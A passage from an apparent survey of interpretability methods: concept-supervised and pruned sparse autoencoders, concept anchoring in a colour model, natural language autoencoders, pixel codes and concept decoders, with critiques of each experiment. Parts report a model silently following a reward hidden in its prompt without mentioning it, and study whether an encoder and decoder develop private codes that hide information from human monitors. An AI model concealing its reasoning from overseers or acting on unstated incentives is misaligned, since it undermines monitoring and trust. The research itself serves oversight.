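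The search resembles an adversarial attack, which makes a tiny change to an image to fool a classifier, so it could change the encoder's output without adding a visible smile. The separate classifier helps check for this, and people also judged pictures from StyleGAN2. They found a smile in 77% of the pictures where swapping should have added one, and in 79% after optimisation. Changing a man into a woman worked in only 18% of cases with swapping and 42% with optimisation.

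Optimisation also preserved StyleGAN2's image quality better than swapping did. The original generator scored 7.66 on a standard measure of how far generated pictures as a group differ from real ones, where lower is better. Swapping raised the score to 9.65, while optimisation left it at 7.67.

Swapping shows what the decoder produces when a particular entry of the code changes. Optimisation shows only that some nearby activation produces the desired picture, so it is better for controlling the generator than for finding out how the decoder uses a concept.

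Neither steerability score measures changes outside the list of concepts, so a smile edit could count as successful even if it also changed the person's hair colour. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. When they pushed the concept scores beyond the swapped values, hair or skin colour sometimes changed too.

Similar edits are possible in the code of a prompt that guides a generator. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) assigns each concept its own group of entries in this code. The researchers replaced the entries for a woman's dark hair with those for blonde hair without changing the words of the prompt.

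### Recording where a concept is

A single score for "beard" does not give the decoder enough information to rebuild a beard in the right place. The missing detail may end up in the unlabelled part of the code, so that switching off the score leaves some of the beard behind. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving each named concept a score between 0 and 1 and a mask that records where the concept appears in the image.

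They trained their autoencoder on the activations of image classifiers. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, judged whether each concept was present, and a segmentation model outlined it. If the vision-language model found no beard, for example, the outline became empty.

Training has three stages. An encoder first learns to predict the scores and masks, which Ding and colleagues call concept tokens. With this encoder fixed, a decoder learns to rebuild as much of the activation as it can from the concept tokens alone. Finally, a second encoder and decoder learn 36 free tokens, without labels, to supply what is missing:

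$$\min\ \lVert D_{\text{free}}(E_{\text{free}}(a)) + \hat a_{\text{concept}} - a \rVert^2 + \lVert E_{\text{free}}(a) \rVert_1$$

Here $a$ is the original activation and $\hat a_{\text{concept}}$ is the part rebuilt from the named concepts. The autoencoder reconstructs each activation from the named concepts first, then uses the free tokens only for the remainder.

To test the separation, Ding and colleagues used facial concepts alone to rebuild activations from photographs of people. They divided the reconstruction error in the background by the error in the face. Facial concepts should rebuild the face better than the background, so the ratio should be above 1. In three layers of a classifier, the ratio was between 1.40 and 1.47, compared with 0.98 to 1.02 for an earlier method that represents each concept by vectors without masks. This is good evidence that the concepts separate faces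 from backgrounds. The test can't show whether they separate a beard from a moustache, since both are on the face.

Ding and colleagues tested the intervention on photographs of faces that a classifier had wrongly labeled as male or female. When the classifier called a man a woman, they raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1. When it called a woman a man, they lowered the same scores to 0. They then decoded the changed scores into an activation and ran the rest of the classifier on it.

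The edits corrected many of the errors. In a vision transformer classifier, they worked better in deeper layers, while in a ResNet they worked well in both shallow and deep layers. Raising a score has a more limited effect than lowering it because the decoder multiplies the score by the mask. A score of 0 removes the beard wherever the mask had put it, but a score of 1 can add only as much beard as the mask already contains.

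These corrections show that editing the decoded concepts can change the classifier's answer, but they are weaker evidence that missing beards caused the original errors. The classifier had got all the edited photographs wrong, and every edit pushed towards the correct answer, so anything that made the activations look more male would have corrected the first kind of error. Editing an unrelated concept by the same amount would have helped to rule this out, but Ding and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

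### Replacing the least useful units of an SAE

Labels can also repair an existing SAE. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* first gives two scores to each of the 65,536 units in the CLIP-based SAE.

The interpretability score measures how well a name fits the unit. An automatic labeller runs many pictures through the network and records the unit's value on each. For each name on a list, it compares these values with CLIP's ratings of how well the name fits the same pictures. The name whose ratings best match the unit's values becomes the concept label, and the strength of that match is the score.

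The steerability score measures whether forcing a unit to a high value makes a model's answer match the unit's label. The researchers used LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures and receives its visual information from CLIP. They gave it a blank white image, forced the unit to a high value, and asked it to say in exactly one word what the image showed. The score is the similarity in meaning between the answer and the label. Forcing a unit labeled "dishwasher" produced the answer "Dishwasher", but forcing one labeled "rubble" produced "Shadow".

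The researchers counted a score as high if it was above the average for all units:

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |

By this standard, 61% of the units were hard to interpret, 56% were hard to steer with, and only 19% did well on both. But this average is an arbitrary threshold, and many units would fall below it even in an excellent SAE. The researchers also tried a more meaningful threshold for steerability, the average for CLIP's own neurons. With that threshold, the share of units that were hard to steer with fell to 27%, and the share that did well on both rose to 29%.

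The scores are not independent either. If the labeller misnames a unit, that unit scores badly on steerability even if it reliably changes the answer to something else.

The researchers next added the two scores for each unit and kept only the best 30,000 units. They compared the names of these units with a list of concepts that a user might want, and added about 2,170 units for the missing concepts. Each new unit learns to match CLIP's estimate of whether its concept is in the picture. The decoder learns to restore the information lost in the pruning and to represent each concept in its output so that the encoder can detect it again. The old units stay fixed during this training.

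Interpretability rose by an average of 32.1% and steerability by an average of 14.5% across three downstream models. The table shows the sources of these gains for LLaVA, with steerability measured with every other unit set to zero.

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added | 0.323 | 0.231 |
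| Kept and added | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The higher average steerability comes almost entirely from deleting weak units, since the kept units alone did as well as the finished autoencoder. The researchers had also selected the kept units using a closely related steerability score, so some improvement was inevitable. The added units were easier to interpret than the kept ones but slightly harder to steer with, though they still did better than the original average. They are useful because they cover concepts for which the user previously had no unit.

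The deleted units had helped the autoencoder reconstruct its input. Setting a single unit to zero raised the reconstruction error about four times as much, on average, when the unit scored low on both measures as when it scored high on both. Much of what the SAE needed for reconstruction was therefore in units that people could neither name nor use. The added concepts helped make up for the loss. CLIP classified 73.8% of test pictures correctly from the new autoencoder's reconstructions, compared with 74.1% from the original SAE's.

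Steerability also depends on the model that receives the reconstruction. For 1,329 named concepts added for both LLaVA and an image generator, the correlation between the two steerability scores was only 0.06. The two systems used different versions and layers of CLIP, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, experimenters should retest a named concept before using it with another model.

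### Tying red to a direction

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* tests a different approach, in which the designer chooses a concept's location before training and then uses labels on very few examples to pull the concept there. The colour autoencoder mentioned earlier is small enough that the researchers could predict an intervention's effect and then compare the prediction with the result.

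The input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. The encoder turns it into four numbers and scales them so that the code $z$ always has length one. Red's assigned direction is $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$. Apart from reconstruction, the basic training objective has two parts:

- The anchor loss, $1 - z \cdot v$, applies only to examples with the label "red". It is zero when the code points exactly along $v$.
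- The separation loss averages $(z_i \cdot z_j)^{100}$ over pairs of examples. Two codes with a similarity of 0.99 add about 0.37, while a similarity of 0.9 adds almost nothing, so only near-duplicates repel each other.

Some models had an extra loss to arrange the vivid colours in a wheel, mainly to make the code easier to read. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples were labelled "red", and the labels were deliberately unreliable. Pure red was labelled "red" 8% of the time, and an orange halfway between red and yellow was labelled "red" 0.8% of the time.

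The researchers suppress red by projecting out its direction, which here means setting the code's first number to zero. Their general formula changes only codes that point towards red.

They expected the resulting error to grow with the square of a colour's similarity to red:

1. Suppression changes the code by an amount equal to its component along $v$, so $\lVert \Delta z \rVert = |z \cdot v|$.
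2. If the decoder is roughly linear, the change in the output is proportional to the change in the code.
3. The error is the average squared change in the output, so it is proportional to $(z \cdot v)^2$.
4. If training has worked, $z \cdot v$ is close to the colour's similarity to red.

Together, these steps give

$$\text{error} \propto \text{sim}(x, \text{red})^2$$

A colour with a similarity of 0.5 should therefore have a quarter of red's error. The last step is an assumption about what training achieves, so the experiment tests the placement of the colours as well as the decoder.

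As predicted, squared similarity accounted for nearly all the variation in error, 99% in the model the researchers selected ($R^2 = 0.99$). They chose this model from 60 training runs partly because its suppression was so selective, but the mean $R^2$ across all 60 was still 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Lime, purple, cyan, black, grey and white showed no measurable increase in error.

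They also predicted the size of the error for pure red. Suppression removes almost all of red's code, so the decoder has little to work with. If it then produces middle grey, the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1 - 0.5)^2 + (0 - 0.5)^2 + (0 - 0.5)^2\big] = 0.25$$

The measured error was 0.284, and the reds came out as dark grey. The researchers describe 0.25 as a theoretical bound, but it is only the error for one particular grey. Black would give 0.33, and a grey with all three values at one third would give 0.22. The measured error confirms that red had largely disappeared, but many shades of grey would have come about as close to 0.25. The relationship across all the colours is much stronger evidence.

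### Why permanent removal needs an empty dimension

Anyone with the model can undo suppression by skipping the extra step. To remove red permanently, the researchers zeroed the weights that compute the first number of the code and the weights that take it as input.

In the same model, deleting the weights damaged cyan about as much as red. The error rose by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, and similarity to red accounted for only 37% of the variation in error. The anchor loss had pulled red towards the positive end of the first number, but nothing had kept other colours away from the negative end, where cyan, red's opposite, had ended up. Suppression did not damage cyan because its formula leaves codes that point away from red unchanged, whereas deleting the weights removes the number whatever its sign. Deletion also raised the error for cyan by 0.25 in a model without the colour wheel.

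Deletion also affects the rest of the code differently, because it happens before the code is scaled to length one. Suppose the encoder's unscaled output for red is $(2,\ 0.02,\ -0.01,\ 0)$. Deleting the first number leaves $(0,\ 0.02,\ -0.01,\ 0)$, which scaling turns into about $(0,\ 0.89,\ -0.45,\ 0)$. The tiny remaining numbers now determine the whole code, and the decoder draws whatever colour lies in that direction. The researchers calculated that a colour chosen at random would give an average error of one third.

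A second type of model, trained to make deletion selective, has a five-dimensional code and two more losses. One loss pushes every example away from the first dimension, and the other pushes codes away from the direction opposite red. Neither needs labels. Both are strong early in training, to empty the first dimension, and the anchor loss later pulls red into it.

In the best of these models, deleting the weights raised red's error by 0.34 and left cyan and the other test colours unharmed. The cube of similarity to red accounted for 98% of the variation in error. This is weaker confirmation than the result for suppression, because the researchers suggested an explanation for the cubic relationship only after observing it.

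The best model's $R^2$ of 0.98 for deletion was not typical. Over 60 runs, the average was 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so some runs were much less selective. The researchers found no fixed loss strengths that worked well, so they varied them during training on schedules tuned by hand.

A concept can also have more than one reserved dimension. Hue is circular, so the researchers confined vivid colours to two of the four dimensions. Deleting both damaged the reconstruction of every hue they tested but left black, grey and white intact.

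The colour experiments benefit from clear labels and a known measure of similarity. With a language model, people may disagree about whether a passage is deceptive, and deception may take many forms. The model's residual stream could also carry the concept past the layer where the designer anchored it.

### What the labels decide in advance

Labels make it easier to target an intervention. Yang, Guo and colleagues gave each of their six types of fact its own entry in the autoencoder's code and added 10,000 unlabelled entries. They could then swap one named entry for another, so that GPT-2 answered a question about one fact with a different fact. The swap succeeded 94.8% of the time.

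They interpret this result cautiously. It is evidence that GPT-2's activations contain the information in an accessible form. But the supervised training produced the neat match between one fact and one entry, and GPT-2 itself may not organise the facts that way. If an experimenter trains an entry to represent birth dates and then finds that it controls them, this shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show how the model divides up its knowledge.

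The list also limits which mistakes the experimenter can notice. Suppose a classifier recognises criminals in photographs by their orange clothing, and the list contains only facial features. Even if the autoencoder represented every face perfectly, the experimenter would have no way to switch off the clothing feature. Errors in the labels matter too. Ding and colleagues warn that a faulty vision-language model could introduce its own misinterpretations into the explanation of the network.

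The unlabelled part of the code reduces this risk because it can represent concepts that were not on the list. In the StyleGAN2 autoencoder, the researchers found unlisted entries for sunglasses and earrings, but people had to find and name them afterwards, as with an ordinary SAE. The unlabelled part can also contain some information about the named concepts (leakage), in which case switching off the named entry removes only some of that information.

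Labels can also be added later, as in *CASL* (2026), which first trains an SAE on an image generator without labels and then learns a linear mapping between some of the SAE's units and named concepts. The labels therefore cannot influence which units the SAE learns, but they also cannot supply a concept that the SAE failed to capture. Training a dedicated entry for a concept makes sense when an experimenter already knows what to test, such as whether a classifier relies on beards. An experimenter who wants to find out what the classifier relies on has to start with a code that was not organised around the expected answer.

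## Deleting and editing concepts written as text or drawn as pictures

Some autoencoders use a description in ordinary English in place of an SAE's learned dictionary, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains. Researchers don't have to name the concepts after training, as they do with an SAE, or limit the autoencoder to a list of concepts, as they do with supervision. People can read the description and edit it by changing a few words. But the decoder may not use a word the way a human reader would, which researchers can test by deleting or rewriting part of the description.

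### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The encoder, called the verbaliser, takes an activation and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The decoder, called the reconstructor, must rebuild the activation from the description alone.

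A language model normally reads tokens, so the researchers insert the activation into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this conversion is necessary because the reconstructor's activation comes from reading that prompt, not the original text.

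Both copies first learn from summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. After that, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, with no correct ones supplied. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each description, and reinforcement learning makes descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start.

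The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\lVert x - D(z) \rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}\,\lVert x - \bar x \rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is an activation, $z$ is its description, $D$ is the reconstructor and $\bar x$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the NLA does no better than always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8, up from 0.3 or 0.4 before reinforcement learning.

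The training objective of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not require its descriptions to be true. For a prompt that contained only the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, one NLA's description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, recommends reading descriptions for their themes instead of relying on single claims, and checking any finding with another method.

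### Deleting a claim

In an NLA, the closest thing to deactivating a concept is deleting a claim from the description. If $z_{-k}$ is the description without claim $k$, the error that the deletion adds is

$$a_k = \lVert x - D(z_{-k}) \rVert^2 - \lVert x - D(z) \rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how deleting claims from the descriptions affected reconstruction error in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the descriptions into claims and judged whether the original text supported each one. On average, deleting a true claim added more error than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text added more error than deleting unrelated ones. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a royal chronicle that the text did not mention. The claim was false, but the reconstructor could still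 use it to infer roughly what the text was about.

These differences were noisy, so the added error for a single claim is only weak evidence of whether that claim is true. One likely reason is repetition. The description of the rhyme mentioned a rabbit in almost every paragraph, so deleting one mention would leave all the others. Even if every mention were deleted, the reconstructor could still produce an activation with "rabbit" in it if the remaining text described a hungry animal that steals carrots. Removing a claim from the text leaves it unspecified whether the concept is present, whereas a zero in an SAE means that the concept is absent.

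Reconstruction error also misses some kinds of information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an activation has length one and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The claim "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the best single guess still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the claim. Deleting this true and informative claim would therefore add no error on average.

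### Replacing a claim with a false one

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed claims instead of deleting them. Dingeto used an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. A second language model rewrote one specific claim at a time to make it false, and Dingeto measured how much worse the reconstruction became. A reconstruction scores 0 if it matches no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. Reconstructions from unedited descriptions scored 0.84.

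Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims, and by more than 0.02 for 4.2%. The true percentages are probably higher, because the method is not very sensitive. In a related check using topics known to be in the activations, reconstruction scores identified the right topic only 28% of the time.

Dingeto also trained linear classifiers to read information directly from the activations. They recovered the general topic about three times as accurately as specific facts, which they rarely recovered. Many details in the descriptions were therefore probably never in the activations, at least in a form that a linear classifier can read.

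The size of the edit mattered a great deal. Setting one entry of an SAE's code to zero leaves the other entries unchanged, but a language model that rewrites a claim may also change the words around it. Dingeto tried two models as editors. One made valid edits only 68.4% of the time, and most of its invalid edits changed too much text, which made claims seem about seven times as important as they were. The results above come from the other model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

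### Steering a model with an edited description

An edited description can also produce a downstream effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reconstruct an activation from both the original description and the edited one, and take the difference:

$$v = D(z_{\text{edit}}) - D(z)$$

This is the decoded difference with its sign reversed, so adding it moves the activation towards the edited text. They rescale it and add it to the original activation:

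$$x' = x + \alpha\, \lVert x \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Dividing by $\lVert v \rVert$ removes the length of the difference, so the strength depends only on $\alpha$, which the experimenter chooses. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation, whether the edit changed one word or the whole description.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model plans its rhyme in advance. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, then added the resulting vector at that one token.

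At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Even the successful lines didn't rhyme with "grab it". The vector evidently changed which word the model wrote without giving it a coherent plan for a new rhyme.

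Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain part of the failure in Opus 4.6.

In the other experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions at the start of the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number when the formula was absent, but almost always gave an even one when it was present, and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the NLA's descriptions, so the researchers edited them to describe a penalty for even numbers instead. They averaged the vectors from five descriptions and added the result at the token where the formula ended.

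The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector added, and it never gave an answer that wasn't a number. Compared with the couplet, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses. In the couplet, the edited description contained "mouse", so the vector might just have made that word more likely. The reward edit changed "reward" to "penalty", and neither word appears in the answer, so the edit could only affect the answer by influencing how the model chose between odd and even numbers.

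The random vector helps rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect, but it doesn't show that the model now treated even numbers as penalised. The model gives odd numbers when there is no reward, so a vector that only erased the information about the reward would also have produced them. An edit that deleted the reward from the description without adding a penalty would have been a useful comparison.

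The result is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers in the first place, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

### Tests for hidden codes

Because the verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code, in which the description carries information to the reconstructor that a human reader could not see. In early runs without the initial training on summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

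Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in the finished NLAs by rewriting descriptions before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Summarising a description in two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, reduced the FVE much more. But those changes also remove information that anyone can read, so the larger reductions are not good evidence of a code.

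Dingeto carried out similar tests on the Qwen2.5-7B NLA:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Hide function words, such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor relies on the content words and their order much more than on the exact wording. This makes a code based on spelling or particular synonyms unlikely, but a code can also use the meanings of words. If the two models used "market" for a forest, a paraphrase might use "bazaar" and a French translation would use "marché", and the reconstructor could still recover the forest.

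Dingeto found codes of this kind in small language models that had learned to predict simple invented stories. Every story followed a template, so the correct content of each description was known exactly. In one story, a girl called Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror. Changing either false detail made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on both. Such codes appeared in all five NLAs that Dingeto trained in the standard way.

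To check that the codes were private, Dingeto gave the same descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser. For the parts of the story where a code had developed, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected the reconstruction, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse at the task.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison using Anthropic's released NLAs for two real language models. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from an unrelated NLA recovered as much information from the descriptions as the original reconstructor did. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better in some tests, which suggests that it and the model that writes the descriptions had developed some conventions of their own.

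Denamganaï also proved that no reconstruction score can rule out such a code. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" in every description, and the reconstructor first swaps them back. Every reconstruction stays the same, but a human reader now always mistakes one animal for the other.

A verbaliser and a decoder can develop a private code only if they train together. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, instead obtain vectors for written concepts from the language model under study. They put a phrase such as "black hole" in a fixed prompt, follow it with a sentence about the capital of France, and record how the phrase affects the model's activations during that sentence. Replacing one concept's vector with another's shifted the model's answers towards those associated with the new concept. This method is not an autoencoder, and it can only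 score phrases that an earlier search has proposed.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Every NLA starts by imitating Claude's guesses about a text, and those guesses are usually sensible. In 2026, researchers who replicated the method on Qwen2.5-7B tested what happens when they are not. They asked Claude for statements that were related to each text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers trained one NLA from these guesses and another from ordinary ones:

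| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3% of its claims were implausible, the NLA with the false start ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible.

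The researchers suggested two explanations. The first is that a few true details may be enough for a good reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when asked to write falsehoods, and the part of a description about the last token matters most for reconstruction. When they trained an NLA from guesses about the last token only, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese origins for Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn to infer the real subject from the false one. Deleting the false claims would help distinguish these explanations, since it should do little harm if true details are enough and a lot if the reconstructor relies on the pattern.

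In another experiment, they ended each of Claude's guesses with the same sentence calling for Carthage's destruction. The verbaliser learned to copy the sentence, then dropped it completely within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence never changed, it used up limited space without carrying any information about the activation. A false claim can survive reinforcement learning if it varies with the text, because it can then be useful to the reconstructor.

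The researchers studied only one small, fairly old language model and trained their NLAs on 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. A claim counted as "plausible" if another language model judged it true of the text, since nobody knows exactly what the activation contains. The researchers also noted that Anthropic's NLA for the much larger Opus 4.6 does better: 64% of its claims about a text's theme and 24% of its claims about details are plausible. Its FVE of 0.61 is lower than that of the researchers' NLAs.

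Lek and colleagues found similar problems in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three models, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more writing faults as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims while training the NLAs for Claude, so the increase may depend on the model or the details of training.

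The descriptions also became more informative as these new NLAs were trained. When another language model used the descriptions to answer questions about the source text, it became better at distinguishing a text from a very similar one with a different answer. A description can therefore contain more useful information and more false claims at the same time.

Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from such descriptions. The reader, a language model, received an NLA's description and had to rank short accounts of a conversation. A score of 0% means it did no better than with descriptions shuffled between conversations, and 100% means a perfect ranking. When the accounts came from different conversations, the score was at least 58% for the Qwen2.5-7B descriptions. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two details, the score fell to 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and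 about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same reader scored at least 92% when it received the conversation itself instead of the description.

Descriptions can also leave out important information. In another test, Denamganaï put a hint in the prompt of a multiple-choice question and checked whether it had changed the model's answer. A linear classifier could detect from the activation whether the hint had changed the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. An experimenter who works only with the text therefore has no claim about the hint to delete.

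### Drawing the code as a picture

Furuichi and Tan built the Pixel Auto-Encoder for a small language model. It turns each activation into a 32-by-32 grid of pixels in 32 colours. The encoder and decoder first learn to pass activations through this grid with no requirement that it look like anything, and at this stage the pixels resemble noise.

To make the grids recognisable, Furuichi and Tan collected 1,613 simple pictures, each standing for a concept. For each concept, they averaged the activations measured one token before the concept's word appears in a text. Each training token gets the picture whose average activation is most similar to its own, and an additional loss pushes the pixels towards that picture. The loss is weak or absent where no concept fits well. In a final stage, the later layers of the language model learn to work with the reconstructed activations.

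Recognisable pictures make the reconstruction worse. Before the final stage, the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with the autoencoder was 0.392, compared with 0.118 without the picture loss. The final stage reduced this from 0.392 to 0.310. At half of all positions, the picture loss had no weight, and the pixels there barely resembled any target.

To find out whether the pictures affect the model's predictions, Furuichi and Tan replaced the whole grid at one token with the picture of another concept. After "My favorite animal is the", the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The picture of a bird changed this to "bird", and the picture of milk changed it to "milk", although "milk" doesn't fit the sentence. They tried 18 pictures at each of four positions in three sentences. The new concept's word entered the model's ten most likely next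 words in 37 of the 72 trials and came first in 14. Depending on the position, the median rank of these words was between 754 and 1,332 before the swaps and between 8 and 24 afterwards.

During training, the decoder learned to produce a certain kind of activation when it received pixels close to the bird picture, so these large effects don't show that it recognises a bird by its wings or beak. An arbitrary pattern would probably have worked as well if it had always stood for "bird". Furuichi and Tan also matched each picture to activations measured just before the concept's word. This favours the test, because the bird picture then largely stands for a state in which the model is about to write "bird".

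A second experiment showed how much depends on details that a viewer would hardly notice. Furuichi and Tan took the tenth of positions where the pixels most resembled their target and gave random colours to a small share of the pixels:

| Pixels changed | Similarity to the target picture | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 0.653 |
| 1% | 0.880 | 1.385 |
| 5% | 0.813 | 3.591 |

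Changing about ten of the 1,024 pixels left the picture almost as recognisable as before but roughly doubled the divergence. The encoder may be storing information in small departures from the target picture (leakage), or the decoder may handle random pixels poorly because it never received them during training. Replacing the encoder's version of a bird with the clean picture of a bird would help to separate these explanations, because it removes the small departures without adding noise. Furuichi and Tan did not report this comparison.

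### Answering questions from a list of concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse list of concepts as the code and a language model as the decoder. For each token, the encoder selects the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts in an activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The decoder receives these concepts and a question about the Llama model, such as whether it is using a shortcut, and writes an answer. The encoder never receives the question, so its selection of concepts cannot depend on what is asked.

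The decoder first learns to predict the text that follows, and then to answer questions about what the model has assumed about a user. It never rebuilds the activation, so this system is not strictly an autoencoder.

In one intervention, Huang and colleagues changed the number of concepts on the list. They gave Llama prompts designed to make it give dangerous instructions, then asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. The decoder mentioned the dangerous request more often with 32 concepts than with 16. With 64, it sometimes did worse, probably because it had never received so many in training. For one type of prompt, giving the decoder the full activations instead of the list more than tripled its success rate, so the activations contained relevant information that the 16 concepts left out.

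In another experiment, they added a concept to Llama's activations and checked whether the decoder would name it. For each of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, they subtracted the activations for an unrelated paragraph from those for a paragraph about the concept. They added the difference while Llama read the message "Hi." and asked the decoder whether Llama was thinking about anything specific. The decoder named the added concept much more often than Llama did when they asked it directly. Because they changed the activations before they reached the encoder, the experiment tests the encoder and decoder together and doesn't show which entry on the list led to the answer.

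To explain individual answers, Huang and colleagues looked at the labels of the active concepts. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half of the time. A concept labeled as referring to legal contexts and responsibility was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. Huang and colleagues describe this as corroboration. The label does agree with the answers that mention liability, but the concept was active in nearly every case, and only about half of the answers mentioned liability. Removing the concept from the list and asking the question again would test whether the answer depends on it. The experimenter would also have to decide whether to fill the empty place with the seventeenth-strongest concept, which could itself change the answer.

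The evidence is stronger for a claim about arithmetic. Llama often states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked what Llama was thinking about besides numbers, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake, so in this case an intervention on Llama itself supports the decoder's answer.

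## Testing whether an intervention affects only its concept

Specificity describes how far an intervention changes its intended concept and leaves everything else alone. To measure it, we need a list of properties the output should have and a number $y_j$ for how strongly each one appears. If concept $k$ should control property $i$, then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_x\,\big[\,y_i(c) - y_i(c^{k \leftarrow b})\,\big]}{\operatorname{mean}_{x,\ j \neq i}\,\big|\,y_j(c) - y_j(c^{k \leftarrow b})\,\big|}$$

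Specificity is the intended change divided by the average change in the other measurements. If deactivating "glasses" lowers the glasses measurement by 0.8 and changes 31 other measurements by an average of 0.01, the specificity is 80. A value near 1 means the intervention changed its target about as much as it changed the other measurements on average.

The ratio doesn't show whether one of the other measurements changed a lot, or whether the intended change was large enough to see. It would also be 80 if 30 of the other measurements stayed the same and one, such as apparent age, changed by 0.31, or if the intended and collateral changes were both a thousand times smaller and invisible. An experimenter should therefore report the intended change and the largest collateral change alongside the ratio.

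### A sound test

A convincing test of specificity has five parts:

1. Choose a property whose presence is known, either because the experimenter built the data or because there are labels that played no part in finding the concept. The best of 16,000 concepts on one set of images will look good on those images partly by luck.
2. Check that the concept is active when the property is present.
3. Deactivate the concept on inputs that have the property, and activate it on inputs that do not.
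4. Repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length. If deactivation subtracts a vector of length 3, the control should subtract a random vector of length 3.
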